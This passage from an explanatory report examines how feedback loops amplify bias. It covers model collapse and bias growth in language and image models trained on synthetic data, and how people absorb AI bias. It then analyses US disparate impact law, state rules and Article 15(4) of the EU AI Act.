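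The review doesn't compile how much engagement each remedy gained or lost. Most of the live tests measured performance, such as the share of users who clicked, and at most three of the ten studies that ran them also measured fairness. Yet 17 of the 24 studies had at least one author from industry, so companies can test remedies on real users. They could measure how a remedy affects different groups of artists, sellers or users in the experiments they already run to count clicks.

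## Language and image models trained on machine-made data

A recommender system influences the clicks it learns from, but each click still records something a person did. Models that generate text or images can learn from synthetic data, which is material that no person produced. If one model associates nursing with women, a model trained on its output can learn the same association.

### Why developers use synthetic data

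Synthetic data is cheap because a model can expand a few examples into a large data set, whereas people write and label slowly and need to be paid. Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, turned 50 instructions into 6,250 in three rounds by feeding a model's output back to it. Developers also need more and more text. Meta trained its first Llama language model on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and Llama 3 on 15 trillion.

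Even developers that don't generate training data collect some machine-made text from the web. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate from a sample of 5.1 million pages that about 24% of web pages contained text written or edited by AI in August 2026. The share has grown by about eight percentage points a year since January 2025. The estimate counts pages, including pages of human writing revised with AI, so it isn't the share of words that machines wrote.

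The share was 11.6% on the best-connected sites, such as those of large institutions, and 27.5% on the least connected, which include small businesses and personal pages. A developer could avoid much synthetic text by favouring the best-connected sites, but would also lose many pages that ordinary people write about themselves.

### How repeated copying loses rare cases

Suppose a data set has 1,000 records of various kinds. A model learns the exact share of each kind and generates 1,000 new records at random, using those shares as probabilities. The next model learns only from the new records, and so on. If a kind of record is missing from one round, no later model can generate it.

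| Records of this kind among the first 1,000 | Chance it is gone after 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 21% | 42% |
| 20 | Almost 0% | 0.2% | 3% |

Rare records disappear first in this example because a small count is more likely to fall to zero by chance. This happens even though each model is as accurate as its data allow and the random draws don't favour common records.

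*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) uses the term "model collapse" for what happens when models are trained on the output of earlier models. At first, the models lose information about rare cases. Later, their output varies little and hardly resembles the original data. The paper also shows that if each generation of records is drawn at random from the previous one, eventually only one kind of record remains. Each kind's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share, so a group with 5% of the records would disappear in 95% of cases.

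Chance alone would take far too long to erase a whole racial group from billions of records. Narrower categories, such as male nurses who trained in one small country, are more at risk of disappearing. Real models also make errors of their own, which can build up from one generation to the next.

Shumailov and colleagues tested this on a small language model. They trained the first generation on Wikipedia articles and each later generation on the previous one's continuations of those articles. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the team kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, performance declined only slightly. They argue that collapse threatens fairness because rare cases often matter to marginalised groups, but their language experiments measured how well the models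 predicted text, not how they treated any group.

### What keeping the original data prevents

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue that it is unrealistic to assume new data replace all the old data in every round. Old pages stay on the web when new ones appear, so data accumulate. The team trained chains of small language models on simple children's stories. Errors on unseen stories increased with every round when each model's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to the earlier data.

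They also proved a version of this result for a simple statistical model. Let the first round of training add one unit of error.

| What the developer does each round | Error added in round *i* | Total after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the old data with the same amount of synthetic data | 1 | 100 |
| Replaces the old data with a growing amount of synthetic data | 1/*i* | 5.2 |
| Keeps all the old data and adds synthetic data | 1/*i*² | 1.6 |

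The total in the last row never exceeds about 1.64, however many rounds follow. The total in the middle row keeps growing, although very slowly, so generating more data is no substitute for keeping the original data.

The limit on average error is a good answer to the prediction that models will become useless, but it doesn't prevent the loss of rare cases. When the same team trained image models on photographs of faces and let the data accumulate, the generated faces still varied by gender but no longer seemed to include glasses or accessories. The children's stories were also a lenient test, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the supposedly real ones. Human writing varies more, so more of that variety could be lost.

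### Why the likeliest answer amplifies bias

Bias can grow even when no kind of record disappears. Taori and Hashimoto (2022) give an example in *Data Feedback Loops* of photographs of women in health care that could show either a nurse or a doctor. Suppose a photo site has 3,000 of these photographs, two-thirds of them labelled "nurse". Each round, users add 1,000 more and label 200 of them. The site's model labels the other 800 and retrains on the whole collection.

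If the model always chooses the most likely label, it tags all 800 as nurses. The share of nurses in the data rises from 67% to 73% after one round and 83% after five, then levels off at 93%. If the model instead picks labels at random, choosing "nurse" two-thirds of the time, the share stays at 67% on average.

The fairer method makes more mistakes. Always answering "nurse" is correct for 67% of the photographs, while random labels are correct for only 56%. A firm that judges its tagging software by accuracy will therefore choose the method that distorts its future data.

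Taori and Hashimoto prove a limit on the distortion:

total increase in bias ≤ δ × (*m* + *k*) / *m*

Here δ is the most that one round of training can add to the bias in its data, *m* is the number of new examples that people label in each round, and *k* is the number the model labels. If the model labels half of the new examples, the total can't exceed twice δ. If it labels 80%, the limit is five times δ. The proof assumes that δ doesn't grow as the data set does, and that people keep labelling as they did before.

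The experiments show how much δ matters. In one, a model labelled the gender of people in photographs of activities where about 70% of those pictured were women. The first model already labelled 90% as women, so the limit guaranteed nothing, and after 16 rounds in which models supplied 80% of the labels, the figure was 97%. For activities dominated by men, the labels shifted towards men. In another experiment, half of the pictures showed dogs and the model was good at recognising them. The share it labelled as dogs rose by less than one percentage point over 90 rounds.

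For text, the team compared sampling from a model's predictions with searching for the most likely sentence. After 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks per passage, a sign of repetitive writing, had risen from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with the search. But amplification isn't always harmful. It favours whatever is already common, and most of the original text wasn't toxic, so the search also made the text less toxic.

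### Chains of models and a group that disappears

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, studied what happens to minorities over longer chains of models. They used two sets of digit images, coloured to create an artificial majority and minority, and two sets of face photographs. In some experiments, each model classified images and learned from its predecessor's labels. In others, a second chain of models also generated the images, each learning from the images its predecessor generated.

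When only the labels came from earlier models, accuracy on the digits fell by 10% to 15% over 40 generations. For the harder of the two digit sets, the difference between the groups' rates of favourable labels grew by about 0.2, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. On FairFace, one of the sets of faces, accuracy at guessing gender dropped from 57% to chance within ten generations. This drop was small because 57% is already poor for a choice between two answers.

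The damage came faster when the images were synthetic too. The images stopped being useful for training after about 15 generations for the easier digits, five for the harder ones and between one and five for the faces. With CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the share of generated faces from the minority gender group eventually fell to zero.

But the minority didn't disappear in every chain. FairFace's images deteriorated while their mix of groups stayed balanced. The easier digits drifted towards a shape like an 8, which happened to belong to the class the researchers had called favourable. That class therefore took over, but the balance between groups changed little. Which groups disappear from a collapsing model's output therefore depends on details that a developer may not be able to predict.

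Ordinary testing could miss all this. When the researchers tested each classifier against its predecessor's labels, accuracy looked close to 100% and the difference in error rates between groups was about zero. They could see the decline only when they tested against the original human labels. A firm that lets old models label its test data would miss the decline too.

Wyllie and colleagues acknowledge that these chains are a worst case, because all the synthetic data came from the immediately preceding models. Using real data for half of the training greatly slowed the decline.

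### Algorithmic reparation

Wyllie and colleagues also tried to use the feedback loop for good, through what Davis, Williams and Yang called algorithmic reparation in 2021. This means designing models to redress past discrimination, even if that requires giving marginalised groups more than an equal share. It can also mean deciding not to use a model at all. The team simulated only a small part of this idea, by choosing more balanced training examples in every generation.

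Suppose a model trains on 100 examples at a time, ideally with 25 from each combination of two groups and two labels. The method draws 125 candidates and fills as many of the 25 places for each combination as it can. If minority examples with a favourable label make up 8% of the data, 125 candidates will include only about ten. The method uses those ten and fills the empty places at random, mostly with majority examples. Drawing more candidates would help but take more resources.

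In the chains where only the labels were synthetic, the selection rule narrowed the gaps between groups for both digit datasets and for CelebA. It didn't improve fairness on FairFace, because the image generator had produced too few faces from six of the seven racial categories for the rule to select from. The improvement was smaller when half of the data were real.

In the chains that generated images, balancing the generators' training data usually preserved minorities better than balancing the classifiers' data. For the harder digits, though, balancing the generators gave a better mix of images but larger gaps in the classifiers' decisions. The researchers note that examples the method selects often go through more rounds of copying, which exposes them to more errors. This may help explain such results. They don't claim to have achieved justice for anyone, since they tested no real application.

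### Does bias grow before the model gets worse?

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) argue in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* that bias becomes a problem well before a model visibly breaks down. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 human-written biographies covering 28 professions. In each of five rounds, they then had the model write new biographies and trained it on them.

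The model generated the text in two ways. In seeded generation, it continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography, so about half of the text was still human-written. In few-shot generation, it was given three real biographies as examples and wrote an entire new one.

After each round, the researchers gave the model real biographies it hadn't trained on, and it chose between two professions for each person. They compared how often it was right about men and about women in each profession, and combined the 28 differences into one gap, in percentage points. They also tested the model on MMLU, a general-knowledge test on which guessing scores about 25%. In a control, they trained the model repeatedly on the human biographies alone.

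| Extra rounds of training | Seeded: gap | Seeded: MMLU | Few-shot: gap | Few-shot: MMLU | Human text only: gap | Human text only: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.18 | 42.14 | 13.18 | 42.14 | 13.18 | 42.14 |
| 1 | 15.84 | 41.97 | 16.36 | 40.55 | 12.57 | 40.31 |
| 2 | 15.37 | 39.54 | 18.82 | 38.80 | 11.31 | 38.19 |
| 3 | 15.90 | 35.54 | 15.64 | 29.23 | 12.44 | 36.29 |
| 4 | 20.37 | 33.82 | 13.93 | 26.85 | 12.57 | 34.57 |
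| 5 | 19.38 | 32.08 | 13.45 | 24.63 | – | – |

The model had to choose between "attorney" and "paralegal". After training on human biographies, it correctly identified male attorneys 20.5 percentage points more often than female attorneys. After five seeded rounds, the gap had grown to 49 points, which would be a serious fault in software that screens CVs.

Proskurina and colleagues stress that the gap grew while perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell from 16.07 to 10.55. That improvement is weak evidence that the model was otherwise working well, because they measured perplexity on the text the model had just trained on, and because it also fell in the control, to 12.01 after four extra rounds.

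MMLU is a better check for collapse. The seeded model's score had dropped by more than six points before its largest rise in bias, which came in round 4. But the score dropped about as much in the control, so the drop probably came from repeated training on a narrow set of biographies, whoever wrote them. Only the models trained on synthetic text became more biased. The seeded results therefore show bias growing without any clear sign of collapse, at least in the four rounds that have a control.

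The few-shot results fit the claimed order better. The gap peaked in round 2, when the model's MMLU score still matched the control's. By round 5, the model scored no better than guessing on MMLU. The gap had returned almost to its starting level, but accuracy on the biographies had dropped from 80% to 72%. Someone who measured only the gap after round 5 would have missed both the earlier bias and the decline in the model's performance.

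The team also ran a version that trained a fresh copy of the original model in each round. With seeded text, the gap rose from 13.18 to 17.51 in the first round while MMLU didn't change. This is the cleanest evidence for the claim, but the gap fell back to 14.15 in round 3 before rising again. The combined figure can also hide large swings in single professions. In the main seeded test, the difference for fashion models went from 21 points in favour of women to 24 in favour of men between rounds 4 and 5. The exact size of the increase is uncertain because the tests used one small model and gave no error ranges.

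Bias doesn't always grow with repeated generation. Kattamuri and colleagues started with instructions at three levels of gender stereotyping and repeatedly had a two-billion-parameter Google model write new ones from them, without retraining it. They measured the share of instructions that were much closer in meaning to typically male or typically female ones. This share rose from 8.0% to 10.9% in the least stereotyped set, and fell from 18.0% to 13.4% and from 27.3% to 20.3% in the other two. They conclude that the model has its own level of bias, at around 11% to 13%, and moves any starting text towards it.

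Three rounds are too few to establish that, especially as the last set was still at 20.3%. A simpler count of stereotyped pairings, such as "she" with "nurse", suggests a much higher level. It rose from 20% to 34% in the least stereotyped set and stayed near 54% in the most stereotyped one. Still, the general idea is plausible, and if the model keeps restoring its own stereotypes, cleaning the starting data won't be enough. Adding gender-swapped instructions, such as ones about male nurses and female engineers, worked better, cutting the average bias of classifiers trained on the text by 91%.

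### Larger models and commercial practice

Commercial developers use much larger models and filter their data. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) tested models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters on data that were up to half synthetic. The larger models could safely use a higher proportion of synthetic data, which suggests that the danger is smaller than it appears in the fairness experiments, which used small models. The tests left out the quality controls that companies use, so commercial models might perform better still. But the tests covered performance, calibration and the character of the output, and the biography experiment suggests that gender bias can grow without showing up in general tests.

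*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) comes closer to commercial practice. It studies models trained on large mixtures of natural text, rephrased web pages and machine-written textbooks. But it covers only one round of training, so it can't show whether a bias would build up over successive models.

Companies have a commercial reason to limit the loop, since a model trained on its own errors is a worse product. Taori and Hashimoto report that Google researchers began watermarking the output of their translation software because they worried it would end up in their training data. A watermark helps a company recognise its own text, but not text from a competitor that doesn't use one.

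### When people learn the bias

Keeping human data in the training data helps less if people have picked up their opinions from a model. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested whether this happens. They showed 50 people groups of 12 faces and asked whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition model trained on their answers labeled groups "sad" 65% of the time.

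Another 50 people then did the task with the model. For each group of faces, they answered, saw the model's answer and could then change their own. They had said "sad" 49.9% of the time when working alone, but in the last part of the session, 61% of the answers they gave before seeing the model's were "sad". There was no significant change when the advice came from other people instead.

The model amplified the bias for much the same reason as the photo-tagging software did. When the researchers trained it on accurate labels tilted three percentage points towards "sad", its bias was also three points. When they trained it on random labels with the same tilt, it answered "sad" every time. When the pictures don't help predict the label, always choosing the slightly more common label is the most accurate strategy. Biased labels are therefore most dangerous in tasks where human judgements are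 inconsistent, and hiring may well be one of them.

Participants still became more biased when the researchers presented the model's answers as another person's, but less so, reaching 55% in the last part. In a separate task, people estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right. A biased program influenced them as much as an accurate one did, though they thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

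The most realistic experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When asked for a photograph of a financial manager, it produced white men 85% of the time, although men of all races hold only 44% of such jobs in the United States. Participants were shown six faces and asked to choose the person most likely to be a financial manager. They chose white men 32% of the time before seeing any of the generated images and 38% of the time after brief exposure to them. A comparison group that saw abstract patterns instead showed no such increase. The researchers don't know how long the effect lasts.

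Accurate software had the opposite effect. In the dot task, working with an accurate program reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, so the same kind of learning can improve human judgement.

Glickman and Sharot didn't train another model on the participants' later answers, so they demonstrated each half of the loop but not the loop repeating. A company could complete the loop without noticing if it retrained a model on decisions from staff who see that model's recommendations. The limit that Taori and Hashimoto proved would then no longer hold, because it assumes that people's labels don't change. The company could protect itself by having staff decide some cases before they see the model's answer. At least some of those decisions would have to come from people who don't normally work with the model, because the participants' first answers had changed too.

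## Discrimination law and the EU AI Act's rule on feedback loops

Two areas of law could push companies to weaken feedback loops more than they would voluntarily. Under disparate impact law in the United States, a firm can be liable for a neutral rule that produces unequal results the firm can't justify, whatever caused them. Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act addresses one cause of unequal results, biased outputs that return as inputs, but sets no limit on how unequal the results may be. As of December 2026, American federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate impact law, and Article 15(4) does not yet apply to most of the systems it covers.

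### Three steps and one screening model

The American legal test comes from employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the company required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, even without intent to discriminate. Congress wrote the legal test into Title VII in 1991.

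Calder, an invented call-centre company, gets applications from 1,000 white and 1,000 Black people. Its software predicts who will stay for at least a year and forwards 800 applicants to recruiters, who hire 200. One input is how far the applicant lives from work. Before Calder bought the software, 110 of every 200 new employees stayed at least a year, and replacing each one who left cost $4,000.

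| | Current model | Model without distance |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants forwarded | 500 of 1,000 | 460 of 1,000 |
| Black applicants forwarded | 300 of 1,000 | 340 of 1,000 |
| Ratio of the two rates | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| New employees who stay a year | 140 of 200 | 138 of 200 |
| Yearly saving from using the software | $120,000 | $112,000 |

A rejected Black applicant who sues must first show that a particular practice causes the unequal effect. The ratio of 0.60 is well below the four-fifths threshold that regulators use as a warning sign. She may not be able to identify which model input is responsible, but the statute lets a court treat a process as one practice if nobody can separate its elements.

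Calder must then show that the model is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". If it succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that Calder refuses to adopt an alternative that would meet its needs with a smaller disparate effect. The model without distance might be such an alternative, although it also falls short of the four-fifths threshold. Calder couldn't set a lower cut-off for Black applicants, because another clause of Title VII forbids different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests.

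### Whether a profitable model is a necessary one

Title VII doesn't define business necessity. Under *Griggs*, the employer has to connect the practice to the job, so Calder's $120,000 is not enough by itself. Calder's better argument is that more employees stay, but this helps only if staying a year matters to the work.

Accuracy has the same limitation. A model could predict recruiters' choices correctly 95% of the time and still provide no evidence of who does the job well. In the Uniform Guidelines, adopted in 1978, federal agencies therefore ask employers to validate a selection method that has an unequal effect, for example by showing that its scores correlate with important elements of work behaviour.

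The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, sets a much lower standard in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The memo concludes that a practice need only be "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Calder would easily meet that standard, as would almost any model that saves money. The memo relies on *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 housing case in which the Supreme Court said that defendants need leeway to explain the valid interests their policies serve.

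That reading is hard to reconcile with the 1991 law. Congress said it was codifying business necessity as the Supreme Court had explained it in *Griggs* and other cases before *Wards Cove*, a 1989 decision that had made the defence easier. Even in *Wards Cove*, the Court said that an insubstantial justification would not be enough.

Profit and necessity overlap more in lending, because a lender needs to be repaid. Under the federal credit rule in force until July 2026, a lender could defend an income requirement that had a demonstrable relationship to creditworthiness. Northgate could probably defend its cut-off the same way. The dispute would then be about whether another model could work as well with a smaller gap.

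### Who has to look for the alternative

Under Title VII, the person suing has to prove that a better alternative exists. The applicant can't train a second model without Calder's records, while Calder's developers probably compared dozens of models before choosing one.

Emily Black and co-authors therefore argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that firms should have a duty to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory models. In their view, a firm can hardly call its model necessary if it could have found an equally accurate one with a smaller gap between groups. The duty would make the search part of the firm's own defence. They find some support in older cases and guidance, but Title VII contains no general duty to search. It refers to an employer who "refuses" to adopt an alternative, which arguably assumes that someone has already shown the employer that alternative.

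The Office of Legal Counsel, by contrast, requires in its memo that the alternative be equally effective, including in cost, and says the employer should win if cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable". Calder's second model would fail because it costs $8,000 a year more. Even a model that was actually as good might fail, because if Calder tested it on 400 past employees, the estimated share who stay would have a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. Calder could therefore call almost any close comparison debatable.

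The memo cites *Wards Cove* for its argument about cost, but the 1991 law requires courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before the Supreme Court decided that case. *Wards Cove* was quoting a 1988 opinion on this point, but only four justices had joined that part of the opinion. Courts may well consider cost, but it's far from settled that any extra cost is enough to reject an alternative.

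The comparison is harder when models learn from their own decisions. Calder knows how long people stay only if it hired them, so selective labels weaken both its evidence of necessity and any search for alternatives that uses the same records. An applicant might propose exploration as the alternative practice. In the hiring study by Li and colleagues, the exploring model had a lower estimated hire rate than the one that only exploited past data. Title VII doesn't specify the period over which to compare practices. A court would probably reject exploration as less effective if it looked at the first year, but might not if it looked at five years. Each retraining also produces a new model, so the results of a single search go out of date.

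### The federal retreat

President Trump's executive order of 23 April 2025, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". It directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing such liability and to review pending cases and existing court settlements. It also directed the attorney general to consider action against state laws that impose it.

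The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which states that the 1974 Act on credit discrimination doesn't authorise disparate impact claims. Federal rules had taken the opposite position since 1977. The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, and adopted the rule as proposed. It took effect on 21 July 2026. The bureau expects lower compliance costs for lenders, but said in the analysis reviewed by the GAO, Congress's audit office, that it lacks the data to quantify them.

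Mortgages are largely unaffected, because the Fair Housing Act still allows disparate impact claims. Consumer Finance Monitor welcomes the change in *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) and expects it to mainly affect credit cards, car finance and personal loans. Northgate's small online loans would be in that group.

The Office of Legal Counsel's memo to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, followed on 9 June. Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission had also ended disparate impact enforcement by August. The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines, and the EEOC planned to rescind the interpretive parts of those guidelines too. Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, reported that final action was projected for November 2026.

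These steps mainly change who enforces the law. The memo doesn't alter Title VII or stop private lawsuits, as Zheliabovskii (2026) explains in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*. It also expressly leaves aside the separate law on age discrimination, and with it the federal age claims in *Mobley v. Workday*. But private plaintiffs rarely have the resources of a federal agency, and someone rejected by software may never learn that its rejection rates differ between groups.

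The credit rule is also under challenge. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn it, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). This was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

### Unequal results and racial decisions

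The best argument for the retreat starts from *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). White firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, did better than others on a promotion exam, and the city discarded the results because it feared a disparate impact suit. The Supreme Court ruled that discarding them was itself discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that the threat of liability pushes employers into decisions based on race, and that the Constitution forbids the government to require such decisions, even indirectly.

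This objection applies to the search for a less discriminatory model. If Calder drops distance from its model, 40 more Black applicants and 40 fewer white ones reach a recruiter, and Calder will have made the change for that result. Under the memo, even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if it is made to alter the racial balance.

Another objection in the memo is the burden on employers. Nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, and the Uniform Guidelines list 34 essential items of documentation for just one type of validation study. A small employer could reasonably find that much paperwork excessive.

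Under the memo, employers can still be liable for refusing an equally effective alternative, but an employer that adopts one to reduce a racial gap might be accused of acting on race. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the memo complicates decisions about whether to keep testing for bias. *Ricci* offers a partial solution, since the Court said employers may consider, before they use a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. Comparing models before deployment looks more like designing an exam than throwing out its results, although no Supreme Court ruling applies that distinction to software.

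Opponents of the retreat say its supporters misdescribe the test. The executive order claims that any difference in outcomes can create a "near insurmountable presumption of unlawful discrimination". But the National Women's Law Center explains in *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"* (2026) that the plaintiff has to prove that a specific practice caused the difference, and that the employer can justify the practice. The center also argues that removing an unjustified barrier helps everyone it excluded. If the distance between home and work turned out to have nothing to do with how long employees stay, dropping it as a hiring criterion would also help white applicants who live far away.

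The most important objection for automated systems is that the Office of Legal Counsel would use unequal results only as evidence of likely intentional discrimination. The developers of the hospital cost score gave it a standard industry label, and there is no sign that they meant to harm anyone. A rule meant to detect hidden motives would miss such cases. Someone who thinks discrimination requires a motive may accept this, but civil rights law would then offer little protection against most of the harms that profit-seeking software causes.

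The legal arguments for the two main federal changes aren't equally strong. The credit statute bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, but it lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court relied on in other statutes, and the Court has never ruled on whether it covers disparate impact. The CFPB's critics have to rely more on history, including a 1976 Senate report that cited *Griggs* and said courts could look at the effects of a creditor's practices. In employment, by contrast, Congress put disparate impact into the statute itself, so the memo's case for a narrow reading depends on the claim that the Constitution requires one. Since 2024, courts no longer defer to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes, so they will decide both questions themselves.

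### What the states require

Some states have acted to fill the gap. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student loan company Earnest. The state alleged that Earnest's underwriting model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and that the company had not tested its models for disparate impact. Earnest agreed to test its models and set up formal oversight of them. No court ruled on the allegations.

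The college variable could also create a feedback loop. If students from a college with many defaults pay higher interest, more of them may default, which would raise the college's average default rate further. The settlement did not depend on this possibility, but regular testing would at least show whether the gap was growing.

In December 2025, New Jersey adopted a broad disparate impact rule that covers employment, housing and lending. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it in September 2026, arguing that the rule forces lenders toward race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The case could test the *Ricci* argument in lending.

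Other rules deal specifically with hiring software:

- Illinois has prohibited employers since January 2026 from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and from using postcodes as a stand-in for protected characteristics.
- California's regulations, in force since October 2025, apply its employment discrimination law to automated systems and make an employer's bias testing relevant to its defence.
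- New York City has required annual independent bias audits of certain hiring tools since 2023, but it sets no maximum gap.

Colorado, by contrast, has loosened its rules. Its 2024 AI Act would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. In May 2026, before the act took effect, the state replaced it with a law that drops this duty, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. The new law also removes the requirement to carry out impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

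Colorado's replacement law mostly requires disclosure. A firm must tell people when automated software materially influenced a decision that left them worse off, such as denying them a loan or charging them more for one. The law is due to start on 1 January 2027 if the attorney general finishes the necessary rules by then, according to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026). A legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

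Disclosure may help someone correct a wrong entry in their file, but it won't reveal a feedback loop. Each notice covers one decision about one person, while a loop shows up in many people's results over time.

### What Article 15(4) requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its fourth paragraph covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after their provider sells them or puts them into use. Developers must build these systems to "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk of biased outputs influencing "input for future operations". They must also address any such feedback loop with appropriate mitigation measures.

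The duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system and markets it or uses it under its own name. A bank that builds its own credit model is a provider too.

Whether a system is high-risk under the EU AI Act depends mainly on its purpose. Annex III lists the relevant uses, which cover only some of the systems that researchers have studied for unequal results.

| Type of system | Position under Annex III |
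|---|---|
| Hiring software | Listed |
| Advertising | Targeted job ads listed, housing ads not |
| Credit scoring of individuals | Listed, except for detecting fraud |
| Insurance pricing | Life and health insurance listed, car and home insurance not |
| Gig work | Listed if software decides terms of work, or allocates tasks by behaviour or personal traits |
| Health care | Listed for emergency triage and for decisions on eligibility for public services |
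| Predictive policing | Some predictions about people listed, forecasts of places not |
| Music recommendations and shop prices | Not listed |

This list omits forecasts of where crime will occur, such as PredPol's. A practice that isn't on the list can still be unlawful, because European equality law prohibits unjustified indirect discrimination.

"As far as possible" is vague, and technical standards are supposed to make it more precise. A company that follows an official European standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for specifications on robustness, including for systems that continue to learn, but the work ran late. A useful standard would have to specify how a provider should measure a loop, for instance with a random sample of decisions made without the model, and how large an effect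 is acceptable. Without these details, a provider could claim to comply by monitoring accuracy, which stayed high in the simulated outcome loop of Pagan and colleagues.

### Retraining and changes in people's behaviour

Article 15(4) most clearly covers software that updates itself in use. Few lenders or employers need to work that way. Northgate trains a model, uses it unchanged for a year and then trains another. One could say that the system continues to learn once a year, or that each version is a finished product that does not learn in use. The rule's purpose favours the broader reading, since the feedback loop is the same either way, but its wording also allows the narrower one.

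Article 10 partly closes this gap. It requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where outputs influence inputs for future operations. This duty applies whether or not the system learns while in use, so Northgate would have to consider how last year's refusals shaped this year's records. Article 10 also allows providers to process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias.

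But examining the available records may not be enough. To discover that it had underestimated its self-employed applicants, Northgate would have to look for missing outcomes and perhaps approve some of those applicants. The Act doesn't expressly require such exploration, although a regulator could treat it as an appropriate mitigation measure.

Article 15(4) is harder to apply to loops that run through people's behaviour. If a refusal by Northgate lowers an applicant's income and so leads to another refusal, the first output has influenced a later input, as the Article describes. But the rule on feedback loops covers only systems that keep learning, so it doesn't apply if the model's settings never change. The hospital cost score could produce the same kind of loop without any retraining, because last year's spending is one of its inputs.

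Other requirements in the Act might help. Article 15(4) also requires high-risk systems to be resilient to errors arising from their interaction with people, and Article 72 requires providers to monitor performance throughout a system's life. But a provider sees only the people who use its system or apply through it. If a group stops applying after many refusals, the provider may record fewer errors. To notice the group's absence, it would need to compare its applicants with the wider population, which neither article specifically requires.

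### When the European rule applies

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, partly because the standards weren't ready. Under the proposal, the rules would start by 2 December 2027 at the latest for the uses listed in Annex III, and by 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The EU institutions reached a political agreement on a delay in May 2026, as Goodwin notes. On that timetable, a credit or hiring model won't have to meet Article 15(4) until December 2027.

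Some systems may avoid the rule on feedback loops for longer. Article 111 applies the high-risk rules to most systems already on the market at the start date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Retraining the same model on new data may not count as a design change. If an employer buys a hiring product in 2027 and retrains it every year on the employer's own decisions, the product could therefore run a feedback loop well into the 2030s without coming under the rule.
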